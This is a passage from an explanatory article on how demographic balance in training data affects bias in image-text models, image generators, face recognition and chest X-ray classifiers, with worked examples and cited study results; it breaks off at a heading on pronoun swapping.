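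R² depends on choices that have little to do with the dataset. It was highest when the photographs used to test CLIP came from LAION-400M itself, and lower when they came from elsewhere. It was also lower for the word list with many adjectives, probably because adjectives often describe things other than people. Among 59 crime words the correlation was weak, even though all but one ("felony") leaned male in both the data and CLIP. The researchers attribute this to the small number of words. The narrow range probably matters too, since there is little variation to explain when nearly every word leans the same way. An audit of the data would have correctly predicted that crime words lean male in CLIP, but it would have been of little use for ranking them by how strongly they lean.

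The correlation also doesn't show that this particular dataset caused the bias. Stable Diffusion's developers trained it on parts of LAION-5B, the larger successor to LAION-400M, yet counts from LAION-400M predicted its bias about as well as they predicted the bias of CLIP models trained on LAION-400M. This is somewhat reassuring for auditors who lack access to a model's exact training data. But it suggests that the counts capture associations common across the web, and that counts from another large web collection might have predicted the bias equally well. In addition, one of the models that helped label the training images also labeled the gender of the people in Stable Diffusion's pictures, so any mistakes it made in both places could raise the correlation.

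The transfer test was inconclusive for race because too few images pair people who are not white with each category. It therefore doesn't show how models are affected by the largest disparity in the audit, that Middle Eastern people appear three times as often in images with crime words.

### Which captions to count

Another way of comparing data with outputs is to measure bias amplification. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, did this for 62 occupations in Stable Diffusion 1.4 and its English training captions. For each occupation they sampled 500 training images and generated 500 pictures with each of four short prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". With G as the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T as the percentage in the training images,

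amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

The average was 12.57 percentage points, but this overstates how much the model worsened the bias in its data, because captions often state a person's gender and the prompts do not. Captions mention gender more often when it is unexpected. In the training data, 68 percent of the images of female mechanics have a caption that mentions gender, compared with 30 percent for male mechanics. If 20 of 100 mechanics are women, removing the images whose captions mention gender leaves about 6 women and 56 men, so the share of women falls from 20 percent to about 10. A model that had learned the data perfectly would therefore generate roughly 10 percent women from prompts that don't mention gender.

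Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison with captions that were progressively closer to the prompts:

| Training captions counted | Prompts | Average amplification |
|---|---|---|
| All that name the occupation | Four short prompts | 12.57 points |
| Those that do not mention gender | Four short prompts | 8.66 points |
| Those most similar to the prompts | Four short prompts | 6.76 points |
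| Most similar and no mention of gender | Four short prompts | 4.35 points |
| All that name the occupation | The captions themselves | 0.68 points |

When the captions served as prompts, the model nearly reproduced the gender balance of its training data. Amplification was low partly because many of those captions specify a gender. Among captions that don't, it was 2.05 points. The calculation also excludes occupations that lean toward one gender in the data and the other in the generated images, which are the worst cases for predicting outputs.

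This explains much of the gap, but the pictures are still just as skewed. People who use an image generator tend to write short prompts, so they get the skewed pictures behind the 12.57 figure. An auditor who counts every image of a mechanic and expects the same proportions in the outputs will underestimate the bias, so it is better to count captions that resemble what users will type. Girrbach and colleagues counted all captions containing a word, including those that mention gender. Counting only captions that resemble the prompts might have predicted more of the bias. Even then, the wording of the prompt would matter. Seshadri and colleagues got mostly men from "A portrait photo of an attorney" and mostly women from "A photo of an attorney at work".

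An image generator's settings also affect how skewed its outputs are, as temperature does in language models. In *How I Met Your Bias*, Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025) used Stable Diffusion 2.1 to generate portraits of a lawyer, changing only the number of steps in which it turns random noise into a picture. The share of men ranged from 94.9 to 98.7 percent, which means the share of women varied about fourfold. In small models trained on data with a known skew, the researchers could make the outputs more or less skewed than the data without retraining. An auditor therefore needs to know a product's settings, as well as its training data, to predict whether its outputs will be more or less skewed than that data.

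Many studies of image generators use labor statistics as the baseline because the training data is unavailable or too large to label. *Newer Is Not Fairer* (2026) compares four generations of Stable Diffusion with the US workforce. It finds that women are under-represented by an average of 27 percentage points in version 1.5, 31 in SDXL and 20 in version 3 Medium. Women make up 48 percent of American scientists but between 1 and 18 percent of the scientists in the generated images. These gaps matter to people who use the models, but they don't measure how much the models amplify bias in their training data, because the baseline is the workforce. For commercial generators, outsiders can usually make only this kind of comparison. *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025) reports that, among commercial generators, Gen-4 exaggerates the gender skew of US occupations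 by 44 percent, while Nova Canvas and Titan G1 V2 reduce it.

### Group totals and larger datasets

A larger LAION dataset had a higher share of captions flagged as hate speech than LAION-400M, though some developers had hoped that collecting more data would dilute its faults. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues, 2023) compared LAION-400M with LAION-2B-en, the 2.3 billion English pairs in LAION-5B. In samples of 3.2 million and 12.8 million captions, the share that a hate-speech detector flagged rose from 0.298 to 0.344 percent, an increase of at least 12 percent after allowing for sampling error.

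They then tested two CLIP models of the same design, one trained on each dataset, by having them choose one of eight labels for each of 597 portraits from a research database. One label was "human being", and the others included "criminal", "thief" and several kinds of ape. The model trained on the smaller dataset chose "criminal" for 14 percent of the Black men, and the model trained on the larger one did so for 77.4 percent. For Black women, the rate rose from 21.2 to 41.3 percent.

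The rise in hateful captions does not indicate a change that large. The detector measured the tone of captions across the whole dataset, regardless of who was pictured, and the test forced the models to pick a label even if none fitted well. A 2024 study of 14 models by Birhane's team, which Girrbach and colleagues summarize, also found that moving to the larger dataset made some large models more likely to label Black and Latino men as criminals and some smaller models less likely to. Each comparison used the same two datasets, so no one could have predicted both results from an audit of the data alone.

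Group totals have a more basic weakness as a predictor because they don't vary with the prompt. LAION-400M's overall share of women is the same for a nurse as for a mechanic, so it cannot explain any of the variation between categories that the transfer test measured. At most, it could help explain a general tilt toward men. Girrbach and colleagues suggest that it does, noting that categories with about equal numbers of women and men in the data tend to lean male in CLIP, but they did not test this explanation.

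Each group's share of a dataset is also hard to measure. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues labeled about 80,000 faces from LAION-5B with two widely used classifiers. One classified 57 to 61 percent of the faces as male, and the other more than 70 percent. That difference is larger than many of the imbalances an auditor would look for. The classifiers agreed better on associations, with men over-represented among angry faces and women among happy ones. The researchers cite earlier work on facial-expression recognition in which unequal group totals affected models only modestly, while associations between groups and expressions could strongly influence predictions.

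The audit that predicted outputs was a count of how often each group appears with each concept, which measures association bias. This takes far more data than counting how often each group appears overall. Even with 200 million labeled boxes, Girrbach and colleagues had enough images to do it only for gender, and the groups with too few images were mostly those the audit had already found to be under-represented.

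## Rebalancing the data of image-text models

Girrbach and colleagues compared LAION-400M with the models trained on it but did not change the data. In *CLIP the Bias*, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues at Google DeepMind changed the data in WebLI, Google's collection of captioned web images, and trained more than 150 CLIP models to see what difference it made.

### How the balancing algorithm works

The team's algorithm, Multi-Modal Moment Matching or M4, corrects representation bias and association bias together by giving every image-caption pair a weight.

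M4 first needs labels for gender and occupation. A classifier labels apparent gender and occupation in the picture, and a text search finds mentions of both in the caption. The two sets of labels can disagree, as with one picture whose caption described a male doctor but which the classifier labelled as showing a woman and no occupation. M4 therefore keeps the sets separate and removes the correlation between gender and occupation in every combination of picture and caption labels.

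The developer then chooses a target share π for each group. Let s be 1 if an example shows the group and 0 if not, let y be 1 if it shows the concept, and let q be its weight. M4 looks for weights that meet two kinds of condition, where ε stands for a small tolerance:

group shares: | average of q × (s − π) | ≤ ε₁

group-concept links: | average of q × (s − π) × y | ≤ ε₂

The first keeps the group's weighted share close to its target in the whole dataset, and the second does the same among the examples that show the concept. If men have their target share overall and also among pilots, knowing that someone is a pilot gives no information about their gender.

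Many sets of weights can satisfy these conditions, and M4 searches for the set whose weights are closest to a common value. It goes through the examples one at a time and keeps a running penalty for each condition. If the weighted examples so far contain too many male pilots, the penalty rises and the next male pilot gets a lower weight. When the conditions conflict, M4 allows some violations but is designed to keep them small.

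In the experiments, each example's weight was between 0 and 1 and was the probability of keeping that example. The team kept 90 percent of the data, the largest share at which the weights could still meet the conditions.

### A small example

Take 1,000 pictures, half of men and half of women, with 100 pilots among them. If gender and occupation were independent, there would be 50 pilots of each gender. Dividing the count that independence requires by the actual count gives the weights:

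| | Men | Women | Weight for men | Weight for women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 80 | 20 | 0.625 | 2.5 |
| Others | 420 | 480 | 1.071 | 0.938 |

After weighting, 10 percent of each group are pilots, and the association bias falls from 0.12 to zero. But 20 pictures of female pilots now count as 50, and weighting adds no variety. Synthetic pictures could add some, although *SynthFaces* (2026), which introduces an artificial dataset balanced by age, race and gender, cautions that the variety within each group depends on the models that generate the images.

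Now suppose that machinery is visible in every picture of a pilot, and also in 140 pictures of other men and 80 of other women. The weights ignore machinery, so it works as a proxy, a feature through which gender and occupation stay connected:

| Pictures with machinery | Men and women before | Men and women after | Share of men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | 80 and 20 | 50 and 50 | 80% → 50% |
| Others | 140 and 80 | 150 and 75 | 64% → 67% |
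| All | 220 and 100 | 200 and 125 | 69% → 62% |

If a model recognizes pilots by their cockpits, the rebalanced data can still lead it to predict that a pilot is a man. The correction even slightly strengthened the link between men and machinery outside aviation, because it gave more weight to examples of men who are not pilots.

The developer can also require balance for machinery, but this leaves less data. If the developer can only drop pictures, as in the M4 experiments, balancing exactly for pilots leaves 880 of the 1,000 pictures, and balancing for machinery as well leaves 760.

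### What balancing changed

Alabdulmohsin and colleagues prepared three versions of the data: the original, one balanced for gender and occupation, and one that also removed the links between gender and 42 proxies. A language model suggested the proxies, which include briefcases, microscopes and vacuums. The team trained each CLIP model on a billion image-text pairs. The models had about 30 million or 100 million parameters for images and about as many for text. The team trained some models on a single version throughout and switched others between original and altered data after 10 or 90 percent of training, to test whether the timing mattered. They ran each setup three times.

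To measure representation bias, the team tested whether the models matched "man" or "woman" more closely to each of 8,000 ImageNet pictures, few of which show people. Without evidence about gender, a model should not favour either word. Training on more of the original data did not reduce the bias toward "man", but balancing the data did, and adding proxies often reduced it further. The data used last had a strong effect even when it made up only a tenth of training. A developer can therefore correct this bias late in training, but a company that later trains the model on skewed data could bring it back.

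To measure association bias, the team showed the models photographs of men and women and compared how well each occupation's name fitted the two groups. Balancing reduced the differences here too, but adding proxies made the result worse. The bias fell gradually as the share of training spent on balanced data rose, whether that data came first or last, so a short correction at the end achieved little.

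The team published most of these results as graphs, but gave figures for a pair of SigLIP models, a newer relative of CLIP. These trained on 10 billion examples from a subset of WebLI filtered for quality, one with balancing (proxies included) and one without. The test draws one picture of a man and one of a woman at random and asks which shows, say, a nurse. The figures are the gap, in percentage points, between how often the model picks each gender, for the occupation with the largest gap:

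| Test photographs | Without balancing | With balancing |
|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 38.8 | 29.9 |
| UTKFace | 38.2 | 33.7 |
| MIAP | 28.4 | 20.5 |

Balancing removed 12 to 28 percent of the gap. On FairFace, the model still picks one gender about 65 percent of the time for the worst occupation. Balancing without proxies might have done better, given the CLIP results, but the team didn't report those figures for SigLIP.

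The loss in performance was small and depended on the setup. In the CLIP models, balancing improved the classification of pictures but worsened the matching of pictures with captions. M4 had removed about a quarter of the adults it could detect. That hardly matters for ImageNet, but it matters more for COCO, a standard test of matching, because about 40 percent of its pictures have captions that mention people. Dropping pictures of people at random had the same two effects. In the SigLIP pair, both abilities improved slightly. Accuracy on ImageNet rose from 77.0 to 77.5 percent, and the rate of finding the right COCO caption among the top five rose from 86.0 to 87.1 percent.

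A side experiment compares balancing with other remedies. The team trained small classifiers to predict income from census records, where the selection rates of men and women differed by 18.6 percentage points:

| Method | Gap in selection rates | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 18.6 points | 14.5% |
| Balancing the data with M4 | 9.1 points | 15.6% |
| Fairness constraint during training | 1.0 point | 16.4% |
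| Randomized decision thresholds after training | 0.8 points | 16.9% |

Balancing halved the gap. The methods that adjust the model or its decisions nearly closed it, but they increased errors somewhat more than balancing did. The team concluded that balancing has an effect but is "insufficient for obtaining fair downstream behavior".

### Why proxies help with one bias and hurt with the other

The difference probably comes partly from how representation bias is tested. The test measures gender bias on pictures that mostly show objects, so removing the links between gender and 42 kinds of object comes close to correcting what the test measures. A general preference for "man" is also a single tendency, which further training can plausibly shift quickly, whereas the link between gender and an occupation rests on many clues.

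In theory, balancing proxies should weaken those links too. But Alabdulmohsin and colleagues point out that a developer would have to balance every proxy to remove all the indirect links between gender and occupation, and that balancing only some can strengthen the connection. They suspect a more practical cause for their own result: the conditions for dozens of objects competed with those for occupations, so M4 met the occupation conditions less well.

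### Balancing in a released model

Google DeepMind later used M4's filtering in a model that anyone can download. Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues (2025) report in *SigLIP 2* that the original SigLIP linked random pictures with men rather than women more than 85 percent of the time, a representation bias of 35.5 percent. The new model of the same size has a representation bias of 7.3 percent. The training method and the mix of languages also changed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of balancing.

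More data alone would probably not have reduced the bias. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) trained SigLIP models on 1, 10 and 100 billion different image-text pairs without balancing them. The models matched 83 to 88 percent of random pictures with "male" rather than "female", with no consistent improvement as the data grew, and association bias did not fall either.

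The fairness results for SigLIP 2 leave out association bias, which balancing had reduced less. Tschannen and colleagues did report accuracy by household income and world region, and found little or no improvement. M4 had balanced the data by gender, so there was little reason to expect improvement on either measure.

When the only problem is that a group has too few examples, raising its share of the data can work well. Wang and colleagues raised seven languages, including Swahili and Telugu, from a combined 0.8 percent of their data to 1 percent each. Performance improved markedly in those languages and fell slightly in widely used ones.

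### The DALL·E 2 filter

Developers also change each group's share of the training data without meaning to. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022) describes how the company removed violent and sexual images from its image generator's training data. OpenAI set the filter to miss as few of these images as possible, so the filter removed about 5 percent of the dataset, mostly harmless pictures.

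To check the filter, OpenAI trained two versions of an earlier generator, GLIDE, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the first produced more men than women, and the second produced almost only men. The filter had also cut the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14 percent and that of "man" by 6 percent. The company suspected that the data showed women in sexualized contexts more often than men, and that the filter itself was biased.

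If the two words had been equally common before, these cuts would lower women's share of the mentions only from 50 to 48 percent. An auditor would hardly notice that, yet the pictures of executives changed visibly. The filter may have removed such pictures at a higher rate than average, or the generator may have amplified a small shift. It is hard to tell because OpenAI gave no counts of the generated images.

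OpenAI corrected the shift with weights, but did not choose the groups by hand. It trained a classifier to guess whether a picture came from the full or the filtered dataset, and set

weight = probability of "full" ÷ probability of "filtered"

A picture with a 0.8 probability of coming from the full dataset gets a weight of 0.8 ÷ 0.2 = 4, because the filter has made pictures like it four times rarer. With these weights, the 14 percent reduction shrank to 1 percent, and the 6 percent reduction became a 1 percent increase. After fine-tuning with the weights, the filtered model behaved much more like the unfiltered one on the biased examples the company had found.

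The rebalancing aimed to match the unfiltered data, so success meant a return to more men than women among the chief executives. OpenAI said explicitly that it was not addressing that original bias. A rule that bans sexual images can thus conflict with a rule that requires representative data when both apply to the same dataset, and an audit done before filtering would miss the conflict.

Later research suggests that other companies' filters have the same effect. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025) examined filters for harmful text and found that every rule-based or classifier-based one removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) reports that a common quality filter, which uses CLIP to discard poorly matched image-text pairs, disproportionately excluded data linked to women, LGBTQ+ people and non-Western regions.

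*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) compared 131 CLIP models and found that the training dataset predicted bias better than model design or size did. Models trained on datasets filtered for performance tended to be more biased. This complicates the good SigLIP result, because a quality filter seems to have helped limit the performance lost to balancing there. Both SigLIP models in that comparison were trained on filtered data, so it cannot show whether the filter itself added bias.

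### Why a balanced image generator can drift

There is less evidence on how changing the training data affects image generators than on how it affects CLIP and SigLIP, and it often addresses a narrower question. *TrueSkin* (2025) reports that the generator SDXL followed requests for a particular skin tone more accurately after it was fine-tuned on pictures labeled by skin tone. This result does not show which people SDXL draws when the prompt mentions no skin tone.

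Generators also have a setting that can undo a balance. Guidance pushes each picture toward the prompt, and the user chooses how hard. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Stay Fair! Ensuring Group Fairness in Diffusion Models Across Guidance Scales*, split the bias at guidance scale w into two parts:

total bias = (share at w − share at a reference scale) + (share at the reference scale − target)

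Balancing the training data acts mainly on the second part. The first arises because guidance exaggerates whatever distinguishes pictures for the prompt from pictures the model would make without one. In a rough calculation that ignores everything except gender,

odds of a woman at w = odds without a prompt × (odds for the prompt ÷ odds without a prompt)^w

Suppose a developer has balanced an occupation perfectly, so its odds are 1, but women make up 60 percent of the people in unprompted pictures, so the odds there are 1.5. At w = 2, the occupation's odds fall to 1.5 × (1 ÷ 1.5)² = 0.67, and only 40 percent of its pictures show women. Kim and colleagues found signs of this tilt in two current generators, SD3 and FLUX.2. Stronger guidance tended to move an occupation toward men unless women already made up more than about 60 percent of its pictures. Balancing each occupation would therefore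 not be enough if the unprompted pictures were still skewed.

In FLUX.2, women's share of the pictures varied by 15.9 percentage points across guidance scales, averaged over 33 occupations. In two versions of Stable Diffusion 1.5 that had been debiased at one scale with other researchers' methods, it still varied by 13.2 and 19.3 points. When Kim and colleagues corrected the guidance without retraining the generators, the three figures fell to 8.4, 7.6 and 9.4 points.

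## Equal representation in face recognition and medical imaging

A face-recognition system or a program that reads X-rays can fail a group by making more mistakes on its members. If the training data contain few people from that group, the obvious remedy seems to be adding more. *Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, found that commercial programs that infer gender from a photograph of a face misclassified darker-skinned women most often. According to *Representation Matters* (Rolf, Worledge and colleagues, 2021), companies responded by collecting more data on the groups their systems had failed, which often raised overall accuracy too. This history is consistent with the AI Act's demand for representative data, but it shows only that more data can help a neglected group. Researchers have since tested whether equal numbers from each group produce equal accuracy.

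### Diminishing returns

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, describe a group's error as a curve that falls with n, the number of training examples from that group:

error of the group = α × n^(−β) + δ

The first term shrinks more and more slowly as examples are added. If β is 0.5, halving the term takes four times as many examples, and halving it again takes sixteen times the original number. The last term, δ, is a floor that more examples cannot lower.

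Rolf and colleagues add a term for the size N of the whole dataset, because a model can learn about one group from examples of another:

error of the group ≈ σ² × n^(−p) + τ² × N^(−q) + δ

They fitted this formula to five datasets. In a collection of skin-lesion photographs, images of younger patients did almost nothing to reduce errors on patients aged 55 or over, for whom p was about 0.2. At that rate, halving the error takes 32 times as many images of older patients. The fitted values are imprecise, but they show that closing a gap by collecting data can take a very large number of additional images.

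The same formula gives a reason to over-represent small groups. In the earlier example, 95 percent of a town's people belong to group A and 5 percent to group B. If both groups have the same σ and p is 0.5, the lowest overall error comes from a training set with about 12 percent of group B, which is more than its share of the population but less than an equal share.

Training on equal numbers of images from two groups gives equal errors only if error depends on the number of images in the same way for both. Chen and colleagues prove that if the available information predicts the outcome less reliably for one group, a model can have equal expected errors only if it gets further information or predicts less accurately than the data allow. In that case, more X-rays of the same kind would not help, but adding a blood test might.

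### Face recognition with different training mixes

Many researchers blamed demographic gaps in face recognition accuracy on skewed training sets. *Exploring Causes of Demographic Variations In Face Recognition Accuracy*, a 2023 review, quotes the assumption that systems built on such data are "bound to produce biased models". On that view, balanced data should remove most of the gap.

Gwilliam, Hegde and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking Common Assumptions to Mitigate Racial Bias in Face Recognition Datasets*, tested this with 89 racial mixes. Each training set contained 5,000 people with 18 pictures each, from a collection that sorts faces into four categories. The models then had to decide whether two photographs showed the same person, a task on which guessing scores 50 percent. Two of the mixes gave these accuracies:

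| People in the training set | African | Asian | Caucasian | Indian | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% from each group | 71.7% | 71.7% | 80.7% | 75.3% | 74.8% |
| 30% African, 23.3% from each other group | 73.0% | 71.8% | 79.3% | 75.2% | 74.8% |

The skewed mix narrowed the gap between the best and worst group from 9 points to about 7.5 without lowering average accuracy. Gwilliam and colleagues conclude that some skewed datasets are fairer than balanced ones, but the evidence for this mix is weak. They give one result per mix, and the variance between groups, their measure of bias, rose from 8.2 to 12.2 when the training set had 83 fewer African people. The evidence that equal shares don't produce equal accuracy is much stronger, because models recognized Caucasian faces best even in mixes where only 20 percent of the people were Caucasian.

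In a separate experiment, repeated five times, the researchers trained each model on faces from only one group. On Asian faces, a model trained on Asian faces scored 71.8 percent, while one trained on Caucasian faces scored 76.4 percent. This may be partly because Asian faces fill more of the frame in the training images than in the test images.

It also matters whether a developer counts people or pictures. Gwilliam and colleagues started with 2,500 people per group and 10 pictures of each person, then added 12,500 pictures to one group, either of the same people or of new people. Adding pictures of the same people nearly always raised accuracy more. A rule that asks for equal numbers of people could therefore leave out much of what affects performance.

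Balancing men and women gave a similar result. For *How Does Gender Balance In Training Data Affect Face Recognition Accuracy?* (2020), Albiero, Zhang and Bowyer trained 42 models using two photo collections, three training methods and seven mixes of men and women. They measured how many genuine matches each model accepted when it wrongly matched only one in 100,000 pairs of photos of different people. When the training data had equal numbers of men and women, and equal numbers of pictures of each, the models did better on men in 22 of 24 comparisons.

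The gap between men and women depended heavily on the test photographs. In the most accurate setup with balanced training, match rates were above 99 percent for both sexes on photographs taken under controlled conditions, but 40.0 percent for men and 22.3 percent for women on web images of varying quality.

For that setup, the gap was smallest on every test when women made up 75 percent of the training set. (The paper's abstract says that a mostly male set minimizes the gap, but the tables and conclusion do not support this for the best model.) On the web images, moving from 50 to 75 percent women cut the gap from 24.6 to 14.0 points, but match rates fell for both sexes, by 13.5 points for men and 2.9 for women. Results on these images are unstable, and a balanced set half the size of the original one did better for both sexes, so the consistent advantage for men is firmer evidence than any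 single percentage.

### Sex balance in chest X-rays

The strongest evidence for representative data comes from medicine. For *Gender imbalance in medical imaging datasets produces biased classifiers for computer-aided diagnosis* (2020), Larrazabal, Nieto and colleagues trained models to detect 14 chest diseases in images from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They varied the share of women from 0 to 100 percent, kept the number of images fixed and gave both sexes the same number of cases of each disease. They repeated the experiment on 20 random splits of the data.

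The team measured performance by AUROC, the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen image with the disease a higher score than one without it. When one sex made up a quarter of the training images, the average AUROC for that sex was significantly lower than with balanced data. Models trained on balanced data did not perform significantly worse for either sex than models trained on that sex alone. The team found the same pattern with other model designs and with CheXpert, a second X-ray collection.

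Balancing the training data did not remove every difference, however. Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues (2023), in *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias*, reanalyzed the NIH and CheXpert collections, using one image per patient so that people with dozens of X-rays would not dominate. For pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, models did better on men in the NIH data whether the training set contained 0, 50 or 100 percent women. In CheXpert, they did better on women.

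One suspected cause was anatomy. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging Applications* (2024) notes that breast tissue can cast a shadow over the lungs and make an X-ray harder to read, even for radiologists. Weng and colleagues tested this by cropping out the lower two fifths of each image, but the gap remained. They also tested models trained on each collection with images from the other, and large gaps appeared only on NIH images, whichever collection the model had been trained on. A difference in anatomy should have produced similar gaps in both collections, so the cause probably lies in how the NIH collected or labeled its images.

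### When a missing group hardly matters

An Italian-led team found that removing a group often changes little. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Is Underrepresentation Overemphasized?*, used five datasets of tabular records and two of medical images. They either removed members of a disadvantaged group from the training data or changed some of that group's positive labels to negative, for instance from "diseased" to "healthy". They left the test data intact. The table gives the gap in true positive rates, the shares of actual positives that a model finds, in percentage points:

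| Dataset and attribute | Original data | Group removed | 20% of positives mislabeled | All positives mislabeled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH chest X-rays, gender | 1 | 6 | 9 | 48 |
| Skin conditions, skin type | 9 | 11 | 16 | 28 |
| Adult (income), gender | 8 | 21 | 21 | 55 |
| Folktables, race | 5 | 5 | 5 | 9 |
| Compas (reoffending), race | 17 | 16 | 21 | 15 |

In the X-ray data, mislabeling a fifth of a group's positive cases did more harm than leaving the group out entirely. This is consistent with the findings of Larrazabal and colleagues, who measured how well a model ranks images within each sex, because the gap in true positive rates between groups can stay small while a model gets worse for everyone.

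Removing a group does little when the same signs predict the outcome in everyone, because the model can learn them from the people who remain. Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, turn this into a test that a developer can run before collecting data. A model converts each image into a list of numbers. Let ε be the distance between two groups' lists among images with the same diagnosis, on a scale from 0 (identical distributions) to 1 (no overlap). For two classifiers that use the same lists but learn from different group mixes, they prove that

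change in a group's accuracy ≤ 2ε + change in overall accuracy

If ε is 0.02 and overall accuracy stays the same, changing the mix can move a group's accuracy by at most 4 percentage points.

Their experiments varied a group's share of the training data from 0 to 100 percent. An X-ray model did equally well on older patients whether or not it had trained on any. A skin-lesion model was almost 10 percent less accurate on pictures from one source if it had trained on none from that source. A group's share had up to ten times as much effect on a model's loss, a measure of its error on the test data, when the team retrained the whole model instead of only its last layer. That may help explain why sex balance affected the results of Larrazabal and colleagues, who trained whole models.

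Alloula and colleagues warn that a company could misuse such results to avoid collecting data on marginalized groups. Estimates of ε are also least reliable for small groups, the ones a representativeness rule mainly protects.

### Labels, shortcuts and hospitals

Counting the patients in each group also doesn't reveal whether their diagnoses are labelled correctly. Many X-ray collections take their labels from software that reads radiologists' reports. Weng and colleagues cite an earlier finding that such software can record "no change from previous" as "no finding", even if the previous X-ray showed disease. If this error is more common in one group, adding patients from that group adds more wrong labels.

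A model can learn errors specific to a group if it can tell who belongs to that group. When Ceccon and colleagues removed features that reveal gender, label errors did less harm. Removing such features from an X-ray is much harder. *Subgroup performance analysis of adaptation strategies for chest X-ray foundation models* (Gupta, Stanley and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simple classifier using the output of one X-ray model could identify a patient's sex with an AUROC of 0.997.

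Models can also rely on signs of treatment rather than signs of disease. Doctors treat a collapsed lung (pneumothorax) with a chest drain, which is visible on an X-ray. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) reports that models more often classify patients without a drain as free of pneumothorax, so they miss more cases among people who have the condition but no drain. If the women in a dataset have drains less often than men with the same condition, a model may miss the condition more often in women, however many women it trains on.

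Different disease rates cause another problem, because a model that has learned that a disease is common in some group may also give higher scores to that group's healthy members. Resampling patient records to make a disease less rare does not necessarily help. Tourt, Rebman and colleagues (2026) did this for stroke in *Does Data Balancing Improve Fairness Across Gender Groups?* Their models detected more strokes, but the resampling introduced significant gaps between men and women.

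A new hospital can change all of these factors at once. *Machine learning for medical imaging*, a 2022 review, lists studies of X-rays, retinas, brains and skin in which accuracy fell on images from another source. Pooling hospitals to balance a dataset can also hide the cause of a gap. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) used data in which all 552 Hispanic test patients came from a single hospital, one of the two that recorded race, so comparing Hispanic patients with others across the pooled data would partly compare hospitals.

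### Removing the most harmful examples

Plain balancing treats all members of an over-represented group as interchangeable. In *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues at MIT (2024) instead look for the particular training examples that cause a model's failures. They train a model on all the data and measure its errors on a smaller validation set with group labels. They then estimate how much each training example raised or lowered the model's confidence in the right answer for each validation example. To score each training example, they average these effects within groups and give more weight to groups where the model does badly. Finally, they remove the examples with negative scores and retrain.

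One test used 50,000 celebrity photographs that a model had to sort into "young" and "old". Young women and old men outnumbered old women and young men by four to one, so the problem was association bias. The methods compare as follows on the group with the lowest accuracy:

| Method | Worst-group accuracy | Photographs removed | Group labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 56.7% | None | None |
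| Balancing by removal | 68.5% | 30,000 | All training data |
| Balancing by resampling | 75.6% | None | All training data |
| D3M | 75.6% | About 10,000 | Validation data only |

D3M clearly beat balancing by removal but only tied with resampling, which shows each group equally often during training. However, D3M needs far less information than resampling about who belongs to which group, which is useful when that information is sensitive. If all the photographs D3M removed came from the larger groups, the remaining dataset was still skewed about three to one, yet it produced better results than the balanced one. An auditor who looked only at group shares would therefore have chosen the dataset that produced worse results.

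Many of the photographs with the lowest scores had wrong labels, which suggests that the method works partly by cleaning the data. It also requires a lot of computing, because the estimates typically come from 100 models, each trained on half the data. Zewe suggests in the university's announcement, *Researchers reduce bias in AI models while preserving or improving accuracy*, that the method might one day help prevent misdiagnosis of under-represented patients, but the paper contains no medical tests.

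### Medical foundation models

Developers now often build diagnostic tools on foundation models, which are already trained on very large image collections. Alloula and colleagues fine-tuned two of these models for chest X-rays. Balancing the fine-tuning data by gender or race had little effect, but balancing it by the angle of the X-ray or the type of procedure raised average group accuracy by two to three percentage points.

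Better performance does not reliably narrow the gaps between groups either. Gupta and colleagues adapted the foundation model RAD-DINO in three ways and tested it on eight labels, mostly diseases. The most complex method had the highest AUROC on all eight, but it widened some gaps and narrowed others. Hiding race from the model would not be a dependable fix, since the version that encoded race most weakly had some of the largest gaps.

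Reported differences in accuracy between groups are small for some new systems. *Bias-constrained multimodal intelligence for equitable and reliable clinical AI* (2026) describes a model whose accuracy on 26 chest diseases ranged from 84.9 to 86.1 percent across three racial groups. The accuracy of human experts working without it varied by 2.7 to 2.9 points. The model was less accurate for older patients, though still more accurate than the experts. But a model can be equally accurate for two groups and make opposite kinds of error for each, as in the earlier hiring example.

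Lotfinia and colleagues built 117 chest X-ray classifiers on nine publicly available models and compared racial groups within each of two hospitals. None of the classifiers had a significant racial gap in AUROC. But a hospital also needs a threshold, the score above which the system reports a disease. With the same threshold for everyone, 107 of the 117 classifiers had a significant racial gap in false alarms at one hospital, with a median of 12 extra false alarms per 100 X-rays without the disease. At the other hospital, 54 did, with a median of 6.

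A model can rank patients equally well within each of two groups but give one group higher scores, for sick and healthy patients alike. A shared threshold then produces more false alarms in that group and more missed disease in the other.

The team then trained 22 more models, some on racially balanced X-rays, and found the same pattern. They balanced the data only for this first stage of training, so balancing it for the final classifier might still help. They recommend that developers and hospitals check the threshold for each group before retraining a model, although they did not test a correction. They cite earlier work by Lotter that narrowed a racial gap in missed diagnoses by using separate thresholds for different X-ray views, which doesn't require knowing a patient's race.

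## Swapping pronouns in a language model's training text

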